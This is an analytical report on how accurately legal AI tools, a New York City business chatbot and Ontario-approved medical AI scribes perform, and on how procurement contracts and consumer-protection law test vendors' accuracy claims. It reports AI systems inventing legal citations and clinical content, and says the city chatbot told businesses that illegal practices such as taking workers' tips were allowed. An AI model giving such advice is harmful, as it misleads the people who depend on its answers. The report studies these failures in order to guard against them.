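In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to "nearly zero". The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include that tool. The researchers had asked for access three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported Thomson Reuters's statement that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. The company then gave the researchers access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

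Thomson Reuters then published a reply by Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management. He wrote that the company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. He reported accuracy of about 90%, and suggested that the study had found more errors partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never asked.

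The 33% error rate may not apply to an ordinary law firm. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately challenging and don't provide an unbiased estimate for everyday use, and they add that only the vendors know what customers typically ask. A hard test is still fair for their purpose, which was to find out whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as vendors claimed. Unusual questions also don't account for all the errors, since hallucination rates remained high on general research questions and the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises.

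Dahn's figure is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero", since 90% accuracy leaves about one answer in ten inaccurate. Buyers also couldn't check the figure, because Dahn didn't publish the questions or the exact counts.

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "error" or "inaccuracy", because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Under that narrow definition, a tool that misreports a real case's holding as its opposite has not hallucinated, so a vendor could report a much lower hallucination rate for the same answers.

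LexisNexis told Steven Lerner of the legal news service Law360 that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate than the study did, but it still used the study in its marketing. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the finding that its product was accurate more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters's. The figures support that ratio, but the Thomson Reuters product was Ask Practical Law AI, which could not search case law. Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's tool.

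### Old rates in current arguments

The researchers ran their tests between March and May 2024 and noticed the products changing during that time. People still quote the results as if they described current products. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) stated in the present tense that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". It attributed the figures to the study's 2025 journal article, so a reader could easily think the tests were a year newer than they were.

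In his LLRX survey of vendors' marketing, Charlotin calls people who use the study against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". He thinks the study was good but already behind the technology when it appeared, and says legal products and general models now invent far less legal material. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that the study did not cover the publishers' newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé.

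Charlotin is right that the old rates don't describe today's products, but he offers no new ones. A buyer who accepts his argument knows only that the products have probably improved, not by how much. Charlotin also rejects the claim that models with retrieval or reasoning never hallucinate. The study is still good evidence that claims in 2024 to have eliminated hallucinations were overstated.

### The Vals reports

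Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has since compared legal products with human lawyers. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) says the first report, from February 2025, covered Harvey, CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Oliver, from the smaller vendor Vecflow. The seven tasks included answering questions about documents, summarising them and editing contracts, but not legal research. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), an automated system scored the responses against reference answers, with no information about which product had produced each response.

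AI tools beat the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025*, a vendor's blog post. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers scored highest in contract editing and in research using US company filings. Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and only one entered the company-filings task, so the lawyers were compared with only one product on it.

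The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, appeared in October 2025. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers from a US firm, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and the vendors did not see them in advance. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing its source. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited authorities 40%, and suitability for sending to a colleague or client 10%.

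The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they averaged six points more on citing authorities. Chance could explain many of the gaps between products, since an accuracy score of about 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of roughly five or six points either way.

The comparison with lawyers needs some care. Vals AI notes that the lawyers' shorter answers may have left out points the reference answers required, and that the lawyers received fewer scores of zero than the AI products. Because an answer could lose marks without containing anything false, 80% accuracy doesn't imply a 20% hallucination rate. The rise from Lexis+ AI's 65% in the Stanford study can't be treated as progress either, since the products, questions and scoring all differed.

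In the study, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction than on the rest. A firm that mostly handles such questions should expect worse results than the overall average suggests.

One participant, Alexi, advertised a non-response rate a quarter of ChatGPT's. That is correct, but it is based on two non-responses for Alexi and eight for ChatGPT, out of 200 questions. According to Vals AI, ChatGPT often still answered from its own knowledge in these cases, and sometimes earned partial credit.

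### Vendors who withdraw

Vals AI tests a product only if the vendor agrees, and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. LexisNexis took part in the first study but, according to a news report reposted by Xira, after Vals AI had written the report it withdrew from every task except legal research. Vals AI then moved legal research to the October study, and the vendors who had signed up for that task chose not to be included. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part in the October study but did not want its results published. As a result, neither report gives a legal research score for LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, the two companies whose products the Stanford researchers had tested.

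Letting vendors withdraw their products from a test can make the market look better than it is. Suppose five products score 60%, 65%, 75%, 80% and 85%, for an average of 73%. If the two weakest withdraw, the published average is 80%, although every published score is correct. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened here, because a vendor may also withdraw over a disputed method or because a new version will soon replace the one tested. A missing score is therefore not evidence of a bad one, but buyers have no reason to assume that an absent product would have scored like those in the report.

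The policy has a practical defence. Vals AI had the vendors' cooperation and could submit each question at least three times, whereas the Stanford researchers had to paste their questions in by hand and could not at first get access to Westlaw's tool. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer. A buyer with enough bargaining power could make the vendor's consent to publication a condition of purchase.

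### Scores for the leading models in late 2026

Among newer results for the models on which such products run, Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* comes closest to testing factual accuracy. It has 262 questions about US immigration law, written and scored using experts' criteria. On 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.1%. The score does not separate false statements from omissions, so the remaining 24.6% is not a hallucination rate. But even the top-scoring model fell well short of answering every question completely and correctly.

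Results are higher on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, where the top three models scored between 88.3% and 88.6% on 1 October 2026. Scores are much lower where answers depend on local information. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that 23 models tested in November 2026 met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local legal services.

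A vendor could therefore quote 88%, 75% or less than 50% for the legal ability of leading models, depending on the test. None of these figures measures the error rate of a configured product. A product might make considerably better local referrals, for example, if it had good retrieval and the vendor supplied a current list of local services.

### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check city rules, as part of its MyCity online service. The chatbot was built on Microsoft's cloud platform. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and published their findings in March 2024.

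New York City's AI chatbot told businesses that they could take a cut of their employees' tips, which is illegal. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It failed to state the minimum wage correctly. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot continued to encourage illegal behaviour when readers then tried their own questions.

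The city kept the chatbot online, and Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe". According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city then improved some answers, apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer, and warned users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

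That month, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing the administration about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

The reporters chose their questions, so their results can't establish an error rate. Mamdani's verdict was a politician's judgment during a budget dispute, not a measurement. The reporters' test is still strong evidence against relying on the chatbot in 2024. The minimum wage and the rules on tips are among the first things a business owner might ask about, so errors on them matter more than errors on the absurd questions some readers tried. A buyer can't infer much from the test about other chatbots on the same platform, because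 their configurations may differ. Other individual incidents, such as the chatbot answer that made Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, also reveal little about other chatbots.

### Court filings with invented material

Charlotin's database is a much larger record of errors in use. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in it in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and has analysed the database.

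Charlotin's entries are court decisions, not individual errors or sanctions. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and he also includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to count every false citation in court filings. In 885 of the US entries, the person who filed the material was representing themselves, and 587 entries involved a lawyer.

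The database provides little evidence of which products cause the errors, because about four-fifths of its 587 US entries involving lawyers do not identify the tool. Vaquill found a named tool in 117. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, six Copilot, five Gemini and three Perplexity. Specialist legal products, including CoCounsel, Spellbook and the Lexis and Westlaw tools, appear in about 30 to 40.

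Even a named product may not have caused the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer listed Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not determine which source had produced the false material. The evidence is stronger in *United States v. Farris*, where the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool.

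These counts cannot be used to rank the products, because nobody has published how many filings lawyers used each one for. Suppose that lawyers used ChatGPT for 100,000 filings and specialist products for 20,000. With 57 entries for ChatGPT and 35 for the specialist products, the rates would be 0.06% and 0.18%, and ChatGPT would look about three times safer. If the numbers of filings were swapped, the rates would be 0.29% and 0.04%, and ChatGPT would look about eight times worse.

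US entries in the database involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. This growth doesn't show that products are getting worse, because more lawyers may be using AI, and judges and opponents may be checking citations more often. The total could rise even while each product's error rate fell, which would fit Charlotin's view that the tools have improved.

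Researchers have begun to estimate how many filings involve AI. According to a November 2026 news item listed by Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI use. Such estimates depend on software that detects AI-written text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a paper that relied on one such detector, partly because the accuracy test cited in that paper did not include legal text. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted filings would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many false citations courts and opponents have missed.

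A law firm can measure the missing error rate for its own work by logging every AI-assisted filing, having someone check all the citations before submission, and recording how many were false and which product supplied them. After 300 filings, it would have a rate for its own questions and products that includes errors no judge would ever see.

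## What public buyers found when they tested vendors

A law firm can log its own filings but has little say in what a vendor must prove before a sale, whereas a government that buys for thousands of users can make vendors take a test first. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, did this when it chose AI scribes, which record medical consultations and draft notes for patients' files. It approved 20 vendors, all of which had submitted notes with errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how this happened.

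### Two recordings, twenty vendors

In the first stage of the selection, vendors only had to state that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored them. Starting in April 2025, clinics could buy from the approved list, but they could still choose other scribes.

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations and asked for the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

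Nine of the 20 approved products invented content. Some notes included referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others read "no masses found", although the recordings contained nothing about masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of those did so in both.

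The audit's chart of errors counts only those six vendors under incomplete information. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a think tank's account of a meeting on health AI, does the same and reports the share as 30%. But 85% of vendors omitted information at least once, making omission the most common error in the test.

The test is good evidence that these failures occur in many products, but it can't show how often any one product fails. Even if both of a vendor's notes were perfect, its error rate could be as high as about 78%, by the formula for error-free tests. A vendor with an error in one of its two notes could have a true error rate from about 3% to 97%. The results also aren't 40 separate trials, because all the vendors worked from the same two conversations. If a patient mentioned a mental-health problem only in passing, that one remark could account for many of the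 17 omissions.

### How Supply Ontario scored the bids

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the second stage. Presence in Ontario, which included local partnerships and the location of the vendor's headquarters, was worth 159.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, excluding bias | 120 | 23% | 83 |
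| Security, including outside reports | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats and related features | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A bidder needed 371 of 530 points (70%) for approval, and no criterion had its own minimum. A bidder with zero for accuracy, security and bias could therefore still be approved, with up to 407 points (530 − 20 − 93 − 10). A bidder with zero for presence in Ontario could reach 371 only by getting full marks for everything else.

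The audit doesn't report that any approved vendor scored zero for accuracy. But approved vendors averaged 12 points out of 20, or 60%, which would have been a failing score if Supply Ontario had applied its 70% pass mark to accuracy separately.

Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' statements about security that it could have checked against documents. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside security audit or certificate, and five submitted no assessment of threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. When a vendor sent an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI. Vendors had to describe their procedures on bias but did not have to supply test results.

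Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use scribes, consider this reliance on vendors' own statements the audit's most important finding. They write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians had been assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor would reasonably assume from this that somebody had checked whether the scribes met those requirements. Vescera (2026) reports in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that one approved vendor's website carried testimonials from doctors who may not exist.

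### Notes generated out of sight

Supply Ontario sent the recordings to the vendors, who generated the notes on their own premises and sent them back. Each vendor signed a statement that its notes were unedited. A vendor could have run a recording five times and submitted the best note without making the statement false.

Suppose a product makes an error on 30% of runs. If the vendor generates five notes from one recording, the chance that at least one is clean is about 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵). The chance of getting at least one clean note for each of the two recordings is about 99.5%. If Supply Ontario had played each recording once and kept the resulting note, the same product would have had a 49% chance of passing (0.7²).

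The calculation assumes that errors vary independently from run to run. Repeating the run would not help a vendor whose product gave the same note every time, although the vendor could still adjust the settings between runs. The vendor would also have to recognise the clean note, which it could do by listening to the recording.

The Auditor General of Ontario found a risk that vendors might make several attempts and submit the best note, but did not report that any did. Choosing the best note could only have made the products look better, so the evidence that they make errors still holds. The comparison between vendors is less reliable, however, because one vendor's first attempt may have been compared with another's fifth.

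### The replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, objected to the audit's conclusions. According to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he said that practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, that the hallucinations had arisen only in testing, and that doctors who used scribes were saving an average of five to seven hours a week. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, replied that the software was in use. She said her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent appointment and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

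As the minister said, the audit describes test results, not harm to patients. But Supply Ontario then approved the products that made these errors, and the audit mentions no requirement that vendors fix the errors and repeat the test.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give security, bias and accuracy more weight. It argued that the scored criteria and the mandatory requirements of the first stage together gave them enough. The first stage did cover some of these topics, but it relied on the vendors' own statements as evidence. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which would stop a bidder from passing with zero for accuracy, even if the weights stayed the same. It also agreed with the recommendation on live demonstrations, but promised only to "consider" them.

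Participants in the meeting described by the C.D. Howe Institute raised a different objection, that AI tools change quickly and the audit's findings apply to products available up to summer 2025. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a laboratory comparison of six scribes, gives the same warning about its own results, because vendors retrain the underlying models.

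Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and others were scenarios written by the researchers. An AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate error it had rated important enough to check, and a third decided when they disagreed. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes.

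Some of the surviving errors resemble those in Ontario. One scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, and two scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. A physician among the researchers checked 21 of the surviving errors and upheld 20. A clinician from outside the study checked a separate sample of 12 and upheld them all. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in real use might have supplied missing names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

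If 31.3% of each Ontario vendor's notes had contained errors, almost half the vendors would have submitted two error-free notes, but none of the approved vendors did. The difference isn't good evidence of improvement, because Ontario's human evaluators may have counted errors that the AI reviewers would have dismissed, and the three products may not be among Ontario's 20.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

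The minister's defence depends on how many errors doctors notice before they sign the notes. OntarioMD told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding a confirmation step, and Supply Ontario said it would look into whether this was feasible. A confirmation would be some evidence that a doctor had reviewed a note, but it would not show how well the doctor had reviewed it.

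Regulators elsewhere also rely mainly on clinicians to catch scribes' errors, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance. It adds that this protection is weaker because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, and because changes to the model can alter the kinds of error clinicians need to look for.

Review helps, as it did with notes made by speech recognition. But speech recognition only transcribes, whereas an AI scribe also decides what to include. A reader can see that a transcribed sentence makes no sense, but nothing in a scribe's note shows that a mental-health problem was left out. In the opinion letter *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that clinicians therefore cannot catch every flaw. They also point out that an error can spread after the note is signed, when another clinician copies it into a later note or a referral.

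Surveys mostly record the errors that doctors noticed. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, and 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. Omissions were the most common concern, appearing in 18% of the rated notes. Neither figure includes errors the doctors overlooked, and the pilot did not measure what a signing doctor would catch.

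Careful review also takes up some of the time that scribes are meant to save. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing, which gives a busy doctor a reason to skim.

Errors that remain after review could matter a great deal in Canada because scribes are now used so widely there. A national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, supports about 1.2 million consultations a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If one signed note in 100 still contained a significant error, 12,000 notes a month would be affected. Nobody has published the true figure. A health authority could estimate it by planting errors in notes of simulated consultations, much as the broadband company could test its own reviewers.

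### Tests and rules elsewhere

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, avoided some of the weaknesses of Ontario's test when it compared two scribes over three days in February 2025. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes how 16 specialists saw people acting as patients while both scribes recorded every conversation. Some scenarios included a translator, a relative or a noisy interruption. Both products were therefore tested under the same conditions, and the vendors could not have heard the conversations in advance.

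A larger study by the same agency compared scribes with human clinicians, which Ontario did not do. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes on each of five simulated visits, and six raters scored every note without knowing its source. UW Medicine (2026) reports that the scribes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

A buyer can use a comparison like this, but not an error count alone, to judge whether the product's notes are worse than the ones they would replace. But the vendors were not disclosed, so the study doesn't help anyone choose between them. The scoring scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite earlier work on emergency-department notes in which two raters' scores on the original version of the scale were almost unrelated.

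Canada Health Infoway's national programme drew on Ontario's early work and added live demonstrations and vendor testing by an outside advisory group. This suggests a public buyer can include live tests without deterring vendors or delaying a large programme indefinitely.

According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England's April 2025 guidance directs hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered with the UK's medicines regulator as Class I medical devices. The Auditor General also says the NHS requires vendors to meet clinical standards meant to establish accuracy. One participant in the C.D. Howe meeting noted that scribes in Canada generally fall outside the rules for medical devices.

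Registration gives a hospital somebody to hold responsible, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may sound. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and when the guidance appeared, manufacturers generally declared the compliance of such devices themselves. The English rule therefore partly resembles the first stage in Ontario. A national registration also can't show how a scribe will perform in a particular clinic. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation of four products at an NHS trust, in which accuracy depended on the type of clinical work, not on the product.

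US federal rules cover testing and contracts in more detail. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to test proposed AI products before buying them, where practicable, and to write contracts that let them monitor performance afterwards. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, called for language model contracts that hold the model to certain principles, including truthfulness in answering factual questions. If an agency ends such a contract because the vendor has not complied, the vendor pays for removing the model.

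The order does not specify how many wrong answers would breach the principle. Every language model sometimes gives one, so an agency would still need an agreed test to enforce the term.

### Contract terms that make a claim testable

If a vendor tells a hospital that fewer than 10% of its scribe's notes contain a clinically significant error, the contract has to define such an error, because the definition can affect the error rate more than the product does. Fox and colleagues gave one AI model the same 1,295 suspected errors under two different instructions. When they told it to reject any error it could defensibly refute, it upheld 9.3% of them. When they asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A vendor and a hospital applying these two standards could sign the same contract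 and disagree about most of the notes. They could avoid this by attaching written marking instructions, with examples that include omissions, and by agreeing on who will do the marking.

The hospital should test products on consultations that it has recorded for the purpose and kept from the vendor until the day of the test. According to the laboratory comparison of six scribes, some products may have been trained on publicly available medical recordings, so they could score better on those than on new ones. The hospital's own recordings can also include the accents, specialties and interruptions that are common in its consultations.

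With 100 recordings, the contract could allow at most four notes with a significant error. A product with a true rate of 10% would pass only about 2% of the time, so a pass would be good evidence for the vendor's claim. A product with a true rate of 2% would pass about 95% of the time. The vendor would therefore risk failing unless its product were comfortably better than its claim. If two people each spent ten minutes on every note, the marking would take about 33 hours in total.

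The test has to be live so that the vendor can't choose its best notes. Hospital staff would play each recording once, through an ordinary user account, and keep the first note. A demonstration in which the vendor chose the conversation would be much weaker evidence, even if the buyer watched it.

After the purchase, the hospital needs to know when the product changes. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number from any of the three scribes they tested, so they could identify the versions only by the dates of their tests. The contract could require a version number on every note and 30 days' notice before the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or the output check. A vendor that rents its model may get less notice from its supplier. OpenAI, for example, gives two weeks for some preview models. In those cases, the contract could require the vendor to pass on the supplier's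 notice at once.

The hospital would have the right to run the test again after each change. It would need some new recordings each time, because the vendor's servers would have processed the old ones. It should also retest at fixed intervals in case the vendor made a change without announcing it. Between tests, the vendor could supply both the draft and the signed version of each note, so the hospital could see which errors doctors had corrected. These records would miss errors nobody noticed, but a sudden rise in corrections would be a good reason to retest early.

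The contract also has to specify a remedy if the product fails, because otherwise the hospital could prove that the claim was false and still have to pay in full. The vendor might have to restore the previous version or fix the fault within a month, and charge less until the product passes. After a second failure, the hospital could end the contract without paying for the rest of the term.

Vendors may object that they cannot accept this risk when a supplier controls the model. That is a fair reason to promise a more modest rate or charge more for a guarantee, but it doesn't justify advertising a rate while refusing any test of it.

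Large buyers can often insist on contract terms. Supply Ontario gave 53 points to vendors that accepted its standard contract unchanged, more than twice as many as it gave for accuracy, and the approved vendors earned an average of 47 of those points. It has since included annual security reports in all its current scribe contracts. It could probably have put an accuracy test in the same contract, and most vendors would have had a strong incentive to accept it.

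The broadband company has no such power, and its vendor may refuse to change a standard contract for one customer. The company could instead pay month by month and test the assistant with a few hundred of its own questions whenever the assistant seems to change. If the assistant failed, the company could cancel, having lost a month's fee and whatever the wrong answers had cost its subscribers.

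## What consumer protection cases require of accuracy claims

The broadband company may be too small to make its vendor agree to a test, but advertising law can still require the vendor to have evidence for the claims in its brochure. The main U.S. rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

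### How US law tests a claim

Since 1983 the FTC has used a three-part test for deception, which the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) summarises. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the point must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product. If an advert targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so a phrase may mean one thing to IT managers and another to the public.

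A company's motive is irrelevant. Its marketing team could still have deceived customers even if the team believed engineers who said they had solved hallucination.

Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the same standards apply when companies market to other businesses, as in many of the FTC's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims. A vendor can also be liable for misleading material that it gives another company to use. If the broadband company copied "sticks to the facts" from the brochure onto its own website, both companies might have to justify the phrase.

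An advertiser must have a reasonable basis ("substantiation") for an objective claim before making it. A vendor that advertises "99% accurate" and only later confirms the figure with a test has still broken the rule. Under the FTC's 1984 policy, if an advert claims a level of support, such as "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that much. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and the cost of testing. The FTC can therefore bring a case without knowing a product's true error rate, by showing that the vendor lacked adequate evidence.

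Vendors don't have to substantiate puffery. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) describes puffery as obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and gives "Like an expert in your pocket" as an example from AI marketing. A claim that a product replaces a lawyer or detects weapons isn't puffery, because someone can check it.

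Claims can be express or implied. If an implied claim isn't reasonably clear from the advert, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers take the advert to make that claim. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance or safety, are material, but it has to take more care with other implied claims. Fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline.

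### The brochure's claims under this test

"99% accurate" is an express, measurable claim about performance, so the FTC would presume that it matters to buyers. The vendor would need relevant test results before publishing it. The law sets no general sample size, but 99 right answers out of 100 would be weak support, since a product with a true error rate of nearly 5% could also produce that result.

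A vendor could defend "sticks to the facts" as puffery, because the phrase contains no number and doesn't specify which facts. The FTC could reply that a buyer who needs an assistant to quote prices would take the phrase as a promise of accurate answers. The words alone don't settle this, so the FTC would probably need a survey. The surrounding text would also matter, because the phrase looks like a description of the product beside "answers only from your documents" but like a boast beside "your pocket-sized broadband genius".

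"Hallucination-free" is easier to classify as objective because a single invented answer refutes it, but a qualified version is harder to classify. The lawyer who relied on Lexis+ AI left out the word "linked" when he repeated LexisNexis's promise about citations. A survey could establish whether other lawyers read the promise as he did.

"Low temperature" is a factual claim, and it is false if the model doesn't permit a low setting. But the FTC would also have to show that the claim is material, and most buyers care about temperature only because they expect a low setting to make the product more accurate. A vendor that puts "low temperature" next to "sticks to the facts" encourages that expectation, so the FTC could argue that the temperature claim implies fewer errors.

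The vendor would struggle to support that implied claim with the published experiments, because temperature usually changed accuracy by only a few points in them. It would do better to test its own product at two temperature settings. An implied claim of more consistent answers would be much easier to support. Regulators may never have considered the question, since none of the cases described here is known to have depended on a temperature setting.

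### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, two figures that are equal. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate referred to summaries, it implies that at most about 54 of those contained a severe hallucination.

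On 18 September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's consumer protection law. His office alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement required no payment. The Texas Attorney General announced that the settlement resolved allegations of false statements about "accuracy and safety", but Pieces publicly disputed this. It told The HIPAA Journal that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products and concerned only its reporting of hallucination rates, which it believed it had stated accurately (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*).

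The settlement's main requirement is disclosure. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either explain what any advertised metric for its generative AI means and how it calculated the figure, or engage an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces must disclose how customers should use its products and how those products could lead to harm. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) adds that Pieces must give customers documentation on training data or models, known limitations and possible misuse.

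The definition matters because Pieces developed its own severity scale and says no industry-wide scale exists for such summaries. Suppose reviewers check 200,000 summaries, find hallucinations in 400 and class one of them as severe. The severe rate is one in 200,000, but the overall rate is one in 500. If the scale counted a wrong drug as severe only when it harmed a patient, the severe rate could stay low even if many summaries named the wrong drug.

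A hospital that knows the definition and the method can spot such a choice and ask how many summaries the reviewers checked. The auditor option gives buyers less information, since Pieces could then leave the definition and method out of its advertising.

The settlement doesn't show whether the advertised rate was right. Texas called it "likely inaccurate" but announced no rate of its own. Supporting an error rate of one in 100,000 by testing would take about 300,000 error-free cases.

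### DoNotPay and Workado

DoNotPay sold a subscription service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, it promised legal documents such as "ironclad" demand letters. The service was a kind of configured product that combined a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the complaint as quoted by Techdirt. The FTC alleged that none of these components was trained on a comprehensive and current collection of US law.

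The FTC's main allegation was that DoNotPay had not tested its claim that the service was an adequate substitute for a lawyer's expertise. That claim went further than the phrase "robot lawyer", which might pass for a joke on its own. The FTC said the company never checked whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and never hired or retained lawyers to assess the quality of its output. The FTC could bring this charge without counting how many of the documents were wrong.

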